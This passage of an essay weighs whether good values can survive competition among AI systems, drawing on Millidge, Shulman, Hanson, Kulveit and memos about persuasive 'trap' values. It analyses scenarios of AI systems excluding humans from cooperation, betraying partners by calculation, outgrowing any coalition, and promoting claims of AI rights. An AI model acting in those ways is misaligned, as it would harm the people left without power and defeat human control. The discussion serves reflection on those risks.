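The commenter also saw how this hope might fail. If technology changes which values are attractive, people have no reason to be content with whichever values the next invention favours, so they should care which inventions come first. A mistake could also be permanent, since people whose values have changed usually won't want to change them back.

Kokotajlo accepted much of this but doubted that the familiar values would remain dominant. Ideas evolve faster than animals do, but he thought technology might soon change even faster, so that conditions would change again before the most attractive values could emerge and become familiar.

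His more basic reply was that even in a stable world it is unclear why attractive values should be good. The conclusion would follow if "good" just meant "like the values people have now", but he wanted to see an argument for that. He pointed out that many false beliefs are attractive, even though reality corrects beliefs more readily than values.

Kokotajlo is right that nothing in the comment guarantees a good result. If good values are those people would endorse on reflection, then the values that persuade people will be good to the extent that the arguments they actually hear encourage reflection. The hope is therefore reasonable only for deliberation that encourages people to reflect. A public inquiry that hears witnesses for two years comes fairly close to that kind of deliberation, unlike a chatbot that gives a lonely user the compliments they like.

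History gives some support to the hope that good values can hold their own. British campaigners against the slave trade won over people who gained nothing from abolishing it, and better criticism of the courts helped end the witch trials. But both changes came after enormous harm, and the critics could point to victims. It is harder to argue against a value that leaves its victims contented or prevents them from existing.

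### Can competition produce kindness?

In a talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that pessimists misunderstand harsh competition, which can preserve variety. Plankton compete fiercely for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection. The plankton example suggests that competition among AI systems could also preserve variety.

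A world with many different values could still be cruel, but Millidge also argues that competition produced human kindness. People who cooperate can beat people who fight alone, so affection and loyalty were useful. Anger helped people to punish cheats. A rule such as "do not steal" saves people from working out each time whether they would get away with stealing. AI systems that compete with one another might develop similar rules for similar reasons.

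Millidge says good values can hold their own in the long run only if the competitors have roughly equal power, remember how others behaved, and can gain from trade.

In a simple game, two traders each gain 3 when both deal honestly and 1 when both cheat. A trader who cheats an honest partner gains 5 and the partner gains nothing, but from then on both always cheat. Honesty earns more than cheating only if, after each deal, the chance of another is above one half. With a 75% chance, an honest trader can expect to gain 12 in total and a cheat 8, while with a 25% chance the honest trader can expect 4 and the cheat 5.3. If one trader is so powerful that the other can neither leave nor retaliate, the powerful trader gains 5 from cheating every time, however often they meet.

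AI systems might meet some of these conditions better than people do. They could remember every past deal, and perhaps inspect each other's workings for deceit. They might also merge instead of bargaining. Power is the most doubtful condition. Millidge observes that an agent stronger than any other is not necessarily stronger than all the others combined, so a coalition could restrain a single powerful system. The argument would no longer apply if one system became stronger than all the others combined.

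Readers of the talk raised a more troubling objection: the cooperators may leave humans out. People have become better at cooperating with one another over thousands of years, but chickens have not benefited. A human who has nothing to trade and cannot retaliate would be in a similar position among AI systems, even if those systems dealt honestly with each other. By the measures used so far, the group would succeed and its members might do well, but humans would not be among them.

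Another reader distinguished friendship from behaviour that looks like it. An agent that cooperates only because it calculates that cooperation benefits it will betray its partner as soon as it calculates otherwise. Evolution made humans care about their friends even when they gain nothing from it, but a clever enough system might cooperate by calculation alone, without caring about its partners.

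These objections leave intact the more modest claim that competition can produce good values and has done so at least once. That is enough to refute the view that competition must destroy everything worth having, but it gives no reason to leave the outcome to competition.

### What does it cost to keep one's values?

Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that a civilisation with good values could survive competition even with one that wants only to expand. He imagined the two spreading through an empty universe, which the first wants to fill with people living rich and happy lives. The first does not have to stop at every star to build cities. It can expand at nearly full speed and create the happy lives later.

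Good values could be only a tiny disadvantage. A space probe that builds copies of itself already has to carry engines, factories and a huge store of knowledge. Instructions to care about happiness eventually might take up a billionth of its memory and slow it by a trillionth. While a rival without them travelled 10 billion light years, the probe would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, which is much less than one unlucky collision could set it back.

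The race to reach other galaxies is also finite, because the universe is expanding and most galaxies are already too far away to reach. A tiny handicap therefore has no time to grow into a large one. Computers can compare copies and correct errors, so the instructions need not mutate on the way as genes do. Once nearly everything is taken, nobody who values happiness has a reason to keep using up resources to go faster.

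Hanson agreed that this could work for a civilisation that held much of the frontier at the start and was patient enough, but he thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that building self-control into a probe is easier than finding a human who has it.

The argument depends heavily on whether settlers can defend what they reach. If defence takes few resources, the patient civilisation keeps the stars it settles. If attackers have the advantage, it may have to put most of its resources into weapons, and no treaty will help against a rival that enjoys building them. Nobody has built these weapons yet, but one reader of Carlsmith's talk made an informed guess of about 80% that defenders have the advantage, mainly because everything in space is far away and takes a lot of resources to reach.

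*Will Values and Competition Decouple?* (2022) challenges Shulman's assumption that preserving values takes few resources. An ambitious agent has to create successors (copies, improved versions or colonies) and make sure they share its goals. An agent that is happy for any successor to flourish can skip these checks. The essay compares such agents to countries whose colonies broke away and became very influential. It also notes that the most powerful societies today are not the ones that work hardest to keep their citizens' values fixed.

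The disagreement is about how large a handicap good values are and how long the handicap lasts. Suppose two groups start out equal, but careful agents grow by 4% a year because they check their successors, while careless ones grow by 5%. The careful group has 28% of the total after 100 years and less than 1% after 500. If the resources run out after a century, however, 28% of a universe is still an enormous amount. A handicap of a trillionth would make no noticeable difference in either case.

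Shulman's figure is plausible for a finished design that engineers copy without changing, but much less plausible while agents are still redesigning their own minds, because each new design may pursue its goals in ways its makers did not foresee. So the danger is probably greatest early on, when new kinds of AI systems appear every few months and developers who skip the checks can release theirs first.

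*Will Values and Competition Decouple?* gives at least a 30% chance that competition will go on shaping values indefinitely. That would make it harder to have AI systems serve unchanged human values forever, but also harder for a system with a pointless goal to keep that goal for a billion years. The essay suggests creating successors whose lives would be worth living in themselves, rather than servants with permanent orders. Their descendants would not share all our values but might keep some, just as humans still carry genes from animals that lived hundreds of millions of years ago.

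### Accepting changed descendants

Hanson has long argued that people should not expect their descendants, human or machine, to share their values. People in 1700 would have found much of modern life shocking, and most of us don't think they were entitled to prevent it. Hanson objects to cultural drift because today's norms may lead to decline, not because they differ from older ones.

The comparison with 1700 is a useful argument against freezing present values, but it is weak evidence that later changes will be good. We approve of the changes since 1700 partly because they produced the standards we judge them by. People in almost any future would also approve of the changes that led to their own values. So would the minds in Bostrom's scenario that never stop working, if they could approve of anything.

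Some changes also matter far more than others. Our descendants could find our music dull and our marriages odd and still live wonderful lives, but they could not if they felt nothing, at least on any hedonist view.

*Will Values and Competition Decouple?* includes a guess that a future run by AI systems with alien values would be 10% as good as one in which humans stayed in control. The commenter on Kokotajlo's essay discussed a figure of 50% for a population whose values had drifted. Losing control to such systems is nearly as bad as extinction if the figure is 10%, but half as bad if it is 50%, in which case preventing extinction deserves relatively more effort. Neither number rests on data, but people who disagree about policy may be disagreeing about how good such a future would be.

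### A disputed example

Some people go further than Hanson and welcome the replacement of humanity by AI. Jan Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, tries to explain why this view might spread whether or not it is true. People who build advanced AI often know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to think of themselves as good, and the prospect of becoming obsolete is sad in any case. An idea that relieves this discomfort is more likely to spread. The idea that AI systems are humanity's rightful heirs relieves it very well, because it lets the builders see themselves as heroes.

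Kulveit argues that the ideas behind such a view are already familiar. Some people despise humanity for its cruelty to animals, and others think progress is unstoppable. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children". AI systems may add to the view's appeal by telling users that AIs are conscious and deserve rights.

A reader objected that someone could write a similar essay about people who worry about AI safety, since they can also see themselves as heroes for saving the world and belong to a community that rewards alarm. The reader also thought it bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that similar concerns applied to the movement predicting doom, and accepted that several examples would have been better than one. In Kulveit's experience, explaining why an ideology spreads tends to weaken it, almost regardless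 of the ideology.

That last remark is a good reason to be careful with such explanations. If they weaken true and false views alike, they too persuade people regardless of what is true. Kulveit does think the view is false and argues against it, for instance on the grounds that most people want their children to inherit the future. Those arguments have to be convincing without help from such explanations.

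Researchers could test the psychological claim separately. If discomfort creates the belief, people should become more favourable to replacement after they start building advanced AI, and more so if they think it dangerous. If they held the view before they took the job, the explanation is wrong about them. Researchers could ask new employees the same questions when they start and three years later, and do the same at organisations that campaign for AI safety.

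### Listening without being captured

People can't correct the mistakes in their values without considering new ones, but if they consider every new value, they may meet one that is harmful and almost impossible to resist. *Balancing exploration and resistance to memetic threats after AGI* (2024) calls a value system a "trap" for someone if merely considering it gives them more than a 50% chance of adopting it permanently, and if it is at most 1% as good as the one they would reach by perfect reflection.

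According to the memo, good values are probably somewhat more contagious than bad ones on average, because it is generally easier to convince people of true things. But the memo suggests this may reverse among the most contagious values, particularly once AI systems can test millions of messages on simulated people.

The more new value systems a person considers, the more likely they are to meet both a very good one and a trap. If one in 20 is very good and one in 100 is a trap, someone who considers 20 has a 64% chance of meeting a very good one and an 18% chance of meeting a trap. After 100, the chances are 99% and 63%, and a trap may leave them no longer free to choose the very good ones they meet.

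A filter would have to separate good ideas from traps before anyone considered them, which is hard because both may be very persuasive. The memo suggests having AI systems simulate how a person would react to an argument, and flagging any argument that seems to persuade by exploiting a flaw in the mind rather than by giving reasons. That would require agreement on what counts as a good reason, and whoever controlled the filter could use it to block any argument they disliked.

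Another proposal in the memo is to let many societies reflect in different ways and trade with one another afterwards. If 10 of 100 societies ended up with good values, those 10 might get much of what they wanted by bargaining with the rest. But a society of locusts would ruin this, because it works only if the others want something in return and keep their promises.

One reader suggested a simpler rule, to listen to any value system that tells its followers to keep listening to others. The rule would exclude a creed that forbids its members to read its critics but, as the reader suspected, not one that praises open-mindedness and leaves its followers too contented to practice it. Another reader proposed checking whether people can still be talked out of a value after they adopt it. A society could test this by having a few hundred volunteers live by a new value for several years, paying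 them to spend some months among people who reject it, and counting how many change their minds.
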